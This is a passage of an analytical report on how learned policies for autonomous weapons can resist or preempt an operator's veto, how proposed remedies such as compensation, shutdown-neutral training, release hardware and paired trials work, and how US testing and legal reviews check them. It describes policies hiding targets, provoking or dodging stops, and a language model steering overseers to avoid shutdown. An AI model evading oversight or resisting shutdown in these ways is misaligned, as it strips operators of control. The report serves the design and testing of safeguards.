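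Much of this is unnecessary if the policy stops learning before deployment. Developers can train it without a simulated operator and add the override afterwards, and Orseau and Armstrong note that the result is safely interruptible. This doesn't remove haste that has other causes; the Dutch interceptor learned to rush without any simulated vetoes. It also doesn't teach the network to obey, since the override does the stopping.

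When weapons learn as a group, interrupting them can change the joint policy they learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to this case.

### Paying the policy for a veto

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless its designers have made it indifferent to the explosion. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to an agent with a shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) describes the method as using one utility function for the normal task, another for shutdown, and a compensatory reward that makes up the difference when the instruction to shut down arrives.

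If the operator vetoed the drone's strike, developers would give the policy the reward it would have earned without the veto. Under plan A the drone always hits when the operator allows it, so that reward is 10, and the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. Plan B is still worth 8, so training now favours waiting. In this example, a smaller reward for vetoed strikes would also be enough, as long as it is above about 3.3.

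Setting the reward for a veto too high causes a different problem. Suppose air defences reduce the drone's chance of a hit to 60 per cent, but a veto still earns 10. An uninterrupted flight now earns 6 on average, so the policy gains 4 whenever an operator stops it. It averages 7.2 if operators veto 30 per cent of its flights, but 9.2 if it learns to loiter near ambulances until they veto 80 per cent. This breaks a requirement in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) that an agent must have no incentive to cause its own shutdown button to be pressed.

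The correct reward for a vetoed flight is 6 here, but it has to vary with each flight's odds of success. If half the flights have a 90 per cent chance of success and half have 30 per cent, a flat reward of 6 is too low for the easy flights and too high for the hard ones. The policy could learn to preempt vetoes on easy flights and provoke them on hard ones. Developers would normally train another network to estimate the odds, but the policy could exploit that network's errors.

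When developers make the estimate also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent may still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button if its compensation is based on the reward it expects once it has reached the button. Suppose developers calculate the drone's compensation after it has begun to turn away, when it would hit only two times in ten. The drone then receives 2 instead of 10, plan A is worth 7.6, and the early dive is again worth more. The paper's alternative is to base compensation on the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

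Even a reward that exactly compensates the policy for being stopped gives it no reason to protect the veto. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists "effective disbelief" among the aims of such methods, meaning that the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. An agent that behaves as if it will never be stopped has no reason to stay in radio contact. If a route behind a hill saves two seconds, training will favour it even if the hill blocks the radio signal.

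Compensation also discards information. In ordinary training, a policy learns from vetoes which targets to leave alone, as well as how to hide them from the operator. If a vetoed flight earns the same reward as a hit, the drone can keep choosing trucks beside hospitals without losing reward, and the commander wastes flights on attacks that an operator will always stop. Safe interruptibility has the same drawback.

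*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 announcement of *Corrigibility*, reported that no proposal had yet met all of that paper's requirements. One requirement was that the agent should pass its shutdown behaviour on to any new subsystems it creates. A small drone doesn't build subsystems, so failing this requirement matters less for it than the difficulty of setting the reward it gets when stopped.

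### Penalties for ignoring an order

A penalty is the easiest remedy to add to a simulator. If the drone continues its attack after a stop order it could have obeyed, the developers subtract 20 from its reward. This discourages the policy from resisting wherever the simulator includes such orders, and gives the network training in responding to the signal.

The penalty does not affect plan B, because no order arrives before the point of no return, so the drone never disobeys one. Plan B is still worth 8 and plan A is still worth 7. Raising the penalty to 1,000 changes neither figure.

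Developers might extend the penalty to strikes where the order came too late. Suppose the operator presses stop just after the point of no return in 10 of every 100 early dives. The penalties cut plan B's value to 6, and plan A scores higher. But if the drone dives even earlier, the order may come too late in only 2 flights out of 100. Even if this lowers the hit rate to 78 per cent, the plan is worth 7.4, so the penalty has made training favour an even shorter warning.

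Penalizing the short warning itself does address preemption. If a strike loses 3 points when the operator has had less than ten seconds of clear view, plan B no longer scores highest, whether or not anyone gave an order. The weak point is the definition of a clear view, because a policy can show its operator the truck for ten seconds from the side that hides the ambulance and still collect the full reward.

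*MONA* (2025) credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can also credit a turn towards the trees with a hit half a minute later. The paper's central theorem is that MONA's training leaves the agent no incentive to control later states, which for the drone would include what the operator is about to see. The overseer must then supply the foresight, and nobody can approve fifty control movements a second, so the method looks more suitable for a planner that chooses a route every few seconds than for the network that flies the drone.

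### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent still has preferences between runs of the same length, so it collects three coins rather than two if shutdown comes at the same moment either way. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

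The proposal avoids Thornley's earlier proof that many agents will prefer to prevent shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that the proof assumes the agent cares only about the results of tampering with its button, not about the tampering itself. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the proof also assumes the agent has complete preferences, and the proposal drops this assumption. Clark concedes that agents with incomplete preferences fall outside the argument that a veto lowers the value of almost any goal, because no single score represents their preferences.

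To train them, developers put the agent through the same task many times in a batch and reduce the reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. On run i they multiply the normal reward by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the batch with the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times out of ten gets 0.59 times the normal reward for another long run and 1.69 times for a short one. The agent cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot take turns. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and to do the task as well as possible within that length.

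Outside training, an agent seldom chooses how long it runs and can usually only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that an agent trained this way will not accept a loss to shift those odds, given further conditions that a competent agent should meet. In one example, an agent makes an average of 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, which uses up one paperclip. An ordinary agent resists because the average is higher. But for any given moment of shutdown, resisting leaves the agent with one paperclip fewer, so the neutral agent allows shutdown.

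Thornley and colleagues first tested the training on very simple agents in nine gridworlds, each with coins and a button that delayed the end of the run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them on new layouts (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). They used A2C and PPO, another policy-search algorithm, so the method does not depend on Q-learning. On a scale where 1 is an even split between run lengths, the agents scored 0.77 with A2C and 0.75 with PPO, compared with 0 for agents trained on an ordinary reward. They also collected about 74 per cent of the coin value available for the length they chose, while the ordinary agents collected 64 and 67 per cent. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this gain and suggest that random choice helps prevent overfitting.

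They also trained a small language model and gave it 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. It did so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a model with ordinary training. A later round used two larger models and scenarios where delaying shutdown had a drawback. The average probability of delaying it anyway fell from 62 to 30 per cent in one model and from 42 to 23 per cent in the other. These are large reductions, but a fully neutral agent would never delay shutdown in these scenarios.

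The theory gives the right answer for the diving drone. The length of a run here is the time until a stop order reaches the drone, if one ever does. Both plans earn nothing in flights where an order arrives in time, while in flights without one, plan A earns 10 and plan B, the early dive, earns 8. Diving early therefore gives up 2 points to make a stop less likely, which a neutral agent will not do.

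Thornley's extended condition can give the wrong answer for an aircraft that survives its own attack. Suppose the aircraft carries one missile, a hit is worth 10, and a stop order comes at the same moment in 30 per cent of missions, whatever the aircraft does. The aircraft can fire before that moment with an 80 per cent chance of a hit, or wait and be certain of a hit if no order comes. Firing early earns an average of 8 whether or not the order comes, while waiting earns 0 if it comes and 10 if it doesn't. Neither choice is better in both cases, so neutrality alone does not decide between them. The extended condition adds up the two cases using weights that developers can set through training. Waiting scores higher only if the stopped case has a weight below 20 per cent, so with the true figure of 30 per cent, the aircraft fires before the order can stop it.

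Thornley acknowledges a related fault and calls it recklessness. In one example, a neutral agent steals $2 for its user instead of earning $1, although the theft makes shutdown almost certain and so probably costs the user a further $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. That is reasonable for an agent handling small sums, but an agent controlling a missile would be shut down only after the strike.

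Neutral agents can also block a stop by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. Similarly, a drone could become harder to stop if training favoured a low approach because it avoids air defences, even though the developers never intended that approach. Thornley recommends providing several ways to shut an agent down. A second radio helps if the drone blocks the first, but extra radios don't give more time to an operator who has one second to decide.

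### A policy that needs the operator's answer

In the off-switch game, an agent that was unsure what the human valued benefited from waiting for the human's decision. A fixed mission score removes this benefit, because a hit earns 10 points regardless of what the operator knows.

Developers could train a policy to accept being stopped by making its score depend on something the drone cannot sense. Each unwanted hit would subtract 20 points, and only the simulated operator could tell which hits were unwanted. The policy could then score well only by giving the operator time to answer and acting on the answer. Training would also favor approaches that give the operator a good view, because hiding bad strikes from the operator would lower the policy's average score.

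This approach addresses both resisting and preempting. Unlike interruptibility and compensation, it also gives the policy a reason to keep the operator informed. The evidence for it is still mostly theoretical, and it depends on what share of simulated strikes are bad. If only 5 per cent are bad, waiting scores just 1 point more than striking at once. If air defences lowered the score for waiting by 1.5 points, training would favour striking at once.

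The policy must also be unable to infer the hidden fact from what it observes. If the simulator places most of the bad targets near towns, the policy can learn to avoid towns and attack elsewhere without waiting. After developers freeze the network, it waits only in states that resemble those where waiting increased its reward during training, and an unfamiliar situation does not make it uncertain again.

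### Limits outside the policy

Engineers can also leave the policy as it is and restrict what its outputs can do. In runtime assurance for aircraft, a separate, simpler system monitors a learned controller and takes over at set limits. The controller can be too complex for anyone to analyse fully, as long as the simpler system is reliable and can still recover the aircraft when it takes over.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has done a similar job for human pilots on the F-16 since 2014. It pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. According to Defence Blog, it runs without any action from the pilot, who can override it. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over the controls.

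The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that mechanics were still servicing the F-16 version in May 2026.

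This is strong evidence that an automatic system can take control of a combat aircraft at the right moment. It is weaker evidence that such a system could protect a veto, because the danger of hitting the ground is much easier to define. A monitor on the drone could count the seconds of video sent to the operator and turn the drone away if it neared the point of no return before sending enough. But the monitor could not detect whether an ambulance was behind the truck, and it would need to calculate how late the drone can still turn, which depends on the speed and angle the policy has set.

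Separate hardware that the policy cannot operate can control the release of a weapon. A missile stays on its rail, or a warhead stays unarmed, until that hardware receives permission. This is the most direct protection against a policy that resists being stopped, because no output of the network can substitute for the permission. If an operator must give permission for each attack, the operator is in the loop, and the drone can no longer strike by preempting a veto. The drone may still present the scene badly, and the operator may approve a strike after one second of video.

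With an operator on the loop, the same hardware can impose a delay, for example by releasing the weapon only after the target has been in view for ten seconds without a veto. If the wait exposes the drone to a 5 per cent chance of being shot down, plan A's 70 wanted hits per 100 missions fall to 66.5, still well above plan B's 56. Plan B, the hasty plan, would destroy more of the right targets only if losses from waiting exceeded 20 per cent. Those losses could easily be higher against an incoming missile, so a ship's crew would need a way to switch the delay off.

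A separate navigation unit can easily enforce limits on area and time, which the Geneva text also includes, but these limits do not give the operator more time to stop a strike.

Making a drone abort its attack by default when it loses contact with its operator removes the reward for hiding. Suppose the drone carried on instead, and flying behind a hill earned it 10 in training, compared with 7 for staying in contact and accepting vetoes. Training would then favour hiding. With the default abort, flying behind the hill earns nothing, so training favours a route that keeps the radio working. The drone must treat the link as lost after a silence shorter than its final dive, or it can still complete the dive before it aborts.

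If an enemy jams the link in a quarter of missions, aborting by default gives up 17.5 wanted hits per 100 missions and prevents 7.5 unwanted ones. With the commander's values of +10 and −20, that loses 175 points and saves 150. On these figures, a commander who considered only the jammed missions would let the drone continue. The reason to abort is that it keeps the policy from learning to lose contact in the other missions.

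### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Resisting a veto | Preempting a veto | Main cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Removes the incentive, but an override must do the stopping | Removes only the haste that vetoes cause | Vetoes no longer teach better target choice |
| Compensation | Removes the incentive if the payment is right | Same limit as above | Provoked vetoes if the payment is too high |
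| Penalty for ignoring an order | Works in situations the simulator contains | No effect, or an even earlier dive | Small |
| Neutrality about run length | Strong in theory, partial in tests | Fails if the weapon can score before the stop | Reckless choices and repeated training runs |
| Score that depends on what the operator knows | Gives a reason to obey | Gives a reason to wait and show the scene | Time spent waiting |
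| Separate release hardware with a delay | Blocks it physically | Guarantees time, but not a useful view | Losses while waiting |
| Abort on lost link | Stops the drone from escaping orders | Covers only lost contact | Every jammed mission |

Separate release hardware is the best protection against a policy that resists being stopped, because it works regardless of what the policy has learned and has little downside when the operator responds promptly. Keeping the policy from preempting the operator requires both an enforced delay and a change to the training. The delay gives the operator time, and the training affects what the operator sees during that time.

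The simulator and the scoring have to fit together. If developers leave the delay out of the simulator, the drone will keep starting dives that the hardware blocks, without having practiced flying away afterwards. If they include the delay but still score only hits, the policy can learn to spend the ten seconds on whichever side of the truck leads to the fewest vetoes. Penalizing bad strikes that an operator could have caught would discourage this, to the extent that the simulated operator resembles the real one.

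## Testing whether a veto works before a weapon is fielded

Developers will have tuned whichever remedy they choose against a simulated operator, so before the weapon enters service, someone has to check that a real operator can still stop it.

### What the directive asks of testers

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, then realistic trials, regardless of how it is procured. Weapons exempt from review by the three senior officials, such as some ships' guns, must still meet this requirement.

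The trials must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed or expected. The drone's low approach behind trees is an example, since the developers rewarded hits and the drone learned the approach in training. Testers who record only hits, misses and unintended engagements would see the low approach as good flying.

Weapons must also work as expected against enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. A tester playing the enemy might jam the drone's link or put out decoys. Countermeasures can affect the veto as well as the hit rate, because an enemy who learns that the operator has one second to decide could place a decoy radar beside a clinic.

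For weapons with AI, testers have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. With a learned policy, this usually means retraining. Even if engineers can retrain a drone's policy in two days, testing the new policy may take longer.

Changes made after the first operational trials need further testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers look for new operating states. The drone's existing states might be searching, tracking and diving. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a fresh trial of the whole system. Yet retraining could cut the time the drone spends tracking from ten seconds to one without adding a state or changing the order of states. Testers would catch this in the retest only if they had listed the operator's time to decide as a critical safety feature, and the department does not define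 that term.

Once the weapon is in service, its owners must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing, such as a move from woodland to desert. Monitoring would also be the first chance to see how operators use the veto in combat, provided the weapon's logs record how long each operator had to use it.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in its performance. Most of the testing clauses support indirect control. The department gives testers much less guidance on how to measure an override.

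### Legal weapons reviews

Lawyers examine new weapons separately. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under the law of war since 1974, and the Pentagon's Directive 5000.01 now requires these reviews. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that the legal review, the senior review and testing are distinct processes that use the same evidence.

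In the American legal review, lawyers decide whether a weapon could be used lawfully. A drone with a useless veto might well pass, since a commander could lawfully send it into an empty desert. The veto matters more if the lawyers approve the drone for use near towns because they expect operators to stop most strikes beside ambulances. In the earlier example, one such strike per hundred missions went ahead with the high approach and four with the low one. The lawyers can't get either figure from a design document, so they depend on testers to measure them.

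Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service modifies one of these weapons, and it does not limit this requirement to substantial modifications. A retrained policy might therefore need a new legal review even if it needs no new senior review. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what evidence the lawyers had.

### Two tests of the veto

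The simpler test is whether the stop command works when an operator sends it. Testers fly the drone at a dummy truck, send the command at set moments before impact and record whether the drone turns away. They repeat this over a weak radio link. The results show how late a command can still stop the strike and whether the policy ignores or resists it. A policy that preempts vetoes passes easily, because the testers send the command on a timetable, while a real operator would first have to notice a reason to send it, such as an ambulance.

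Testers need paired trials, with and without an active supervisor, to find out whether the policy behaves differently when a veto is possible. They might prepare 200 scenes with different terrain, weather and truck positions. The drone attacks each scene twice from the same launch point, in random order. An operator with a stop button watches the video on one flight. The other flight has no supervisor, and testers set every input that could reveal this, such as the link status, to indicate that no one is supervising. In some scenes they hide an ambulance near the truck without telling the operator.

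On the supervised flights, testers record when the operator presses stop but do not pass the command to the drone. This lets each flight run to its end so that testers can compare it with its paired flight. A separate safety cut-off protects the test range.

Three measures are useful:

- **Veto opportunities per mission** are the attacks in which the operator had long enough to judge the target. Since even the fast engagement in the earlier time budget needed 9.75 seconds, testers might count only attacks with at least ten seconds of clear view before the point of no return.
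- **Time left to the operator** runs from the first clear view to the point of no return. The shortest times matter more than the median, because a median of twelve seconds can hide one flight in twenty with a single second.
- **The share of vetoes that arrive in time** depends on what testers count. Suppose 100 flights had a hidden ambulance, operators pressed stop on 40 of them, and 38 of those presses came in time. That is 95 per cent of the attempted vetoes but only 38 per cent of the strikes that called for one. The lower figure exposes a drone that keeps the ambulance out of view.

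Three imaginary policies show how to read the results:

| Policy | Median time left, supervised | Median time left, unsupervised | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 12 s | 12 s | The operator usually has time |
| Reactive | 4 s | 12 s | The drone hurries when a veto is possible |
| Hasty | 1 s | 1 s | Supervision changes nothing, and the veto is useless |

The pairing cannot detect the hasty policy's problem if the simulator taught it to dive early everywhere. A frozen network can react to a supervisor only through its inputs, and this one would dive early whether or not anyone was watching. One second is still too short for a veto, regardless of why the policy hurries.

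A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a fairly consistent difference. Suppose the supervised flight left less time in 120 of the 200 pairs and more time in the other 80. If supervision made no difference, either result would be equally likely in each pair, and a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

### How many clean trials are enough

Showing that a bad event is rare takes far more flights. If the event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

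(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Bounding the rate of bad events below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without one. If one trial goes wrong, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the same claim needs about 4,700 trials. Even then, a force that launched 10,000 drones could see ten bad events without contradicting the test results.

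The X-62A, a modified F-16, made 21 flights in about nine months. At that pace, 3,000 flights would take more than a century. Small drones are much cheaper to fly, but a military service would still struggle to run thousands of test flights with real operators every time it changed the software.

The bound also applies only to the kind of mission in the trials. If an ambulance is near the truck in five missions out of a hundred, 3,000 ordinary missions include about 150 with an ambulance. If the trials produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate in those missions is 2 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. Testers can get a tighter bound by including an ambulance in a much larger share of trials than a commander would expect in the field.

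A requirement about time is easier to test. Suppose operators must get eight seconds with a clear view in at least 95 per cent of attacks. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 59 flights if every flight meets the limit, 93 if one falls short, or 124 if two do. A service could afford this many real flights, with real operators, for each major version of the drone. The flights could show, for example, that operators usually get only one second, though there would be too few to measure how often a rare, disastrous strike will occur.

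### Why a clean record may not carry over

Simulators can supply the thousands of missing flights, and the Department of Defense wants testers to use them whenever feasible. But every simulated flight repeats the simulator's errors. If the simulated video is sharper than the operator's real feed, even three million flights without a failure will overstate how quickly a person can spot an ambulance. The simulated operator's behavior is also a guess. Testers have to check both the video and the simulated operator against real flights before relying heavily on the simulated results.

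Repeating a scene adds little evidence if the policy behaves almost identically every time. Flying 30 scenes 100 times each is then closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in service. In a new place, a policy can still fly well but pursue the wrong target, just as the CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal when experimenters moved the coin. An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. If a decoy that fools the drone appears in one random scene out of 10,000, then 3,000 random trials will probably miss it, but an enemy who discovers it can use it on every mission. Testers learn more by searching for such failures than by adding random flights, though the results of that search don't give a failure rate.

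If a language model plans the mission, testers would have to consider whether it recognises the trial, because advanced language models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and might then behave differently than they would in service. A small flight policy receives sensor readings and probably has no representation of being tested. It could still respond to something present only on the range, such as a safety radio, so testers should vary such signals.

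Retraining causes the most practical trouble, because clean trial results apply only to the version tested. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, and that testing can take longer than a supplier needs to develop the next version. If a company retrains the drone every two weeks and a full set of trials takes six weeks, each version will be replaced before its trials are finished.

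### When retraining calls for a new senior review

The directive doesn't specify how much retrained algorithms must change before they "substantially differ" from the approved ones and are no longer covered by the approval. A contractor could define the algorithm as the network's structure and the surrounding code. Retraining would then never require a new review, because it changes only the network's numerical weights. If the algorithm is instead the whole mapping from what the drone observes to what it does, retraining always changes it, and the three officials would have to reconsider the drone every two weeks.

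The reference to the scope of the approval supports a better reading, in which the approval covers the time operators have to veto a strike as well as the code. If officials approved the drone because operators had at least eight seconds in 95 per cent of trials, a version that leaves one second is outside what they approved, even if its code is identical. A version that hits more trucks but still leaves eight seconds remains within the approval. This reading works only if the approval records that trial result.

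A change to the training reward deserves more suspicion than a change to the training data. Adding a time penalty, or scoring stopped episodes differently, can reverse which approach training favours. An inspector who compares the software on board two drones will not find such a change, because the reward is calculated only in the simulator. Developers should have to disclose any change to the reward and repeat the paired trials.

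A practical approach would be to retest after every change to the reward and reserve senior review for versions that leave operators less time than the approved figure. Sending every new reward to senior officials would go too far, because some changes make a policy less hasty, as they did for the Dutch interceptor. If each correction needed three senior signatures, developers might leave a known fault in place.

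### The state of the US testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, oversees the standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons. The office also assesses whether weapons on its oversight list have met those standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

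In his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth argued that redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that the cuts could speed up fielding but would risk removing independent oversight.

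A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that quotes the audit in detail. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. For about two months, staff also had no access to the central database of test results, which an outside contractor managed.

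As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, a procurement path for rapid prototyping and fielding. The auditors heard concerns that the services might be using this route to avoid operational testing. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic trials for an autonomous drone bought this way, but the service that wants the drone may be the only one judging the trials. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes on this route.

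The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its testing office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported in July. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as anticipated. The office also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, all its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. Without them, outsiders are less likely to learn whether a weapon left its operators enough time to use a veto.

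### Proposals for faster reviews

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed yearly after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and argues that competitors kept deploying autonomous technology in the meantime. It also requires testing, calls for standard test methods within 120 days and includes plans for an AI test range. Later in September, Wood and Hamilton still treated revising the review requirements as one of the remedies under discussion.

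There are good reasons to review weapons quickly. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone that waits six months for approval may be useless by the time it arrives, and the troops it was meant to protect will have gone without it. A slow review can also delay a fix that gives operators more time.

Within a week of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that compressed testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces (Gallego, 2026). An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This is a strong argument for trials against adaptive adversaries, and those trials are among the slowest to prepare.

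Some of the delay comes from starting tests late. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, partly with digital twins, which are detailed simulations matched to a real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but by August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to Senator Warren's office. Wood and Hamilton similarly want review to run alongside development, arguing that a fault found at the end forces costly rework of every version built on it.

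One proposal is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. This could be very useful for a veto, because developers may decide how to score a stopped training episode months before any official sees the drone, and an adviser could question that choice while it is still easy to change. But the advisers would work at the company's discretion, and the company could decline to run paired trials, so an independent tester would still have to run them before the drone was fielded.
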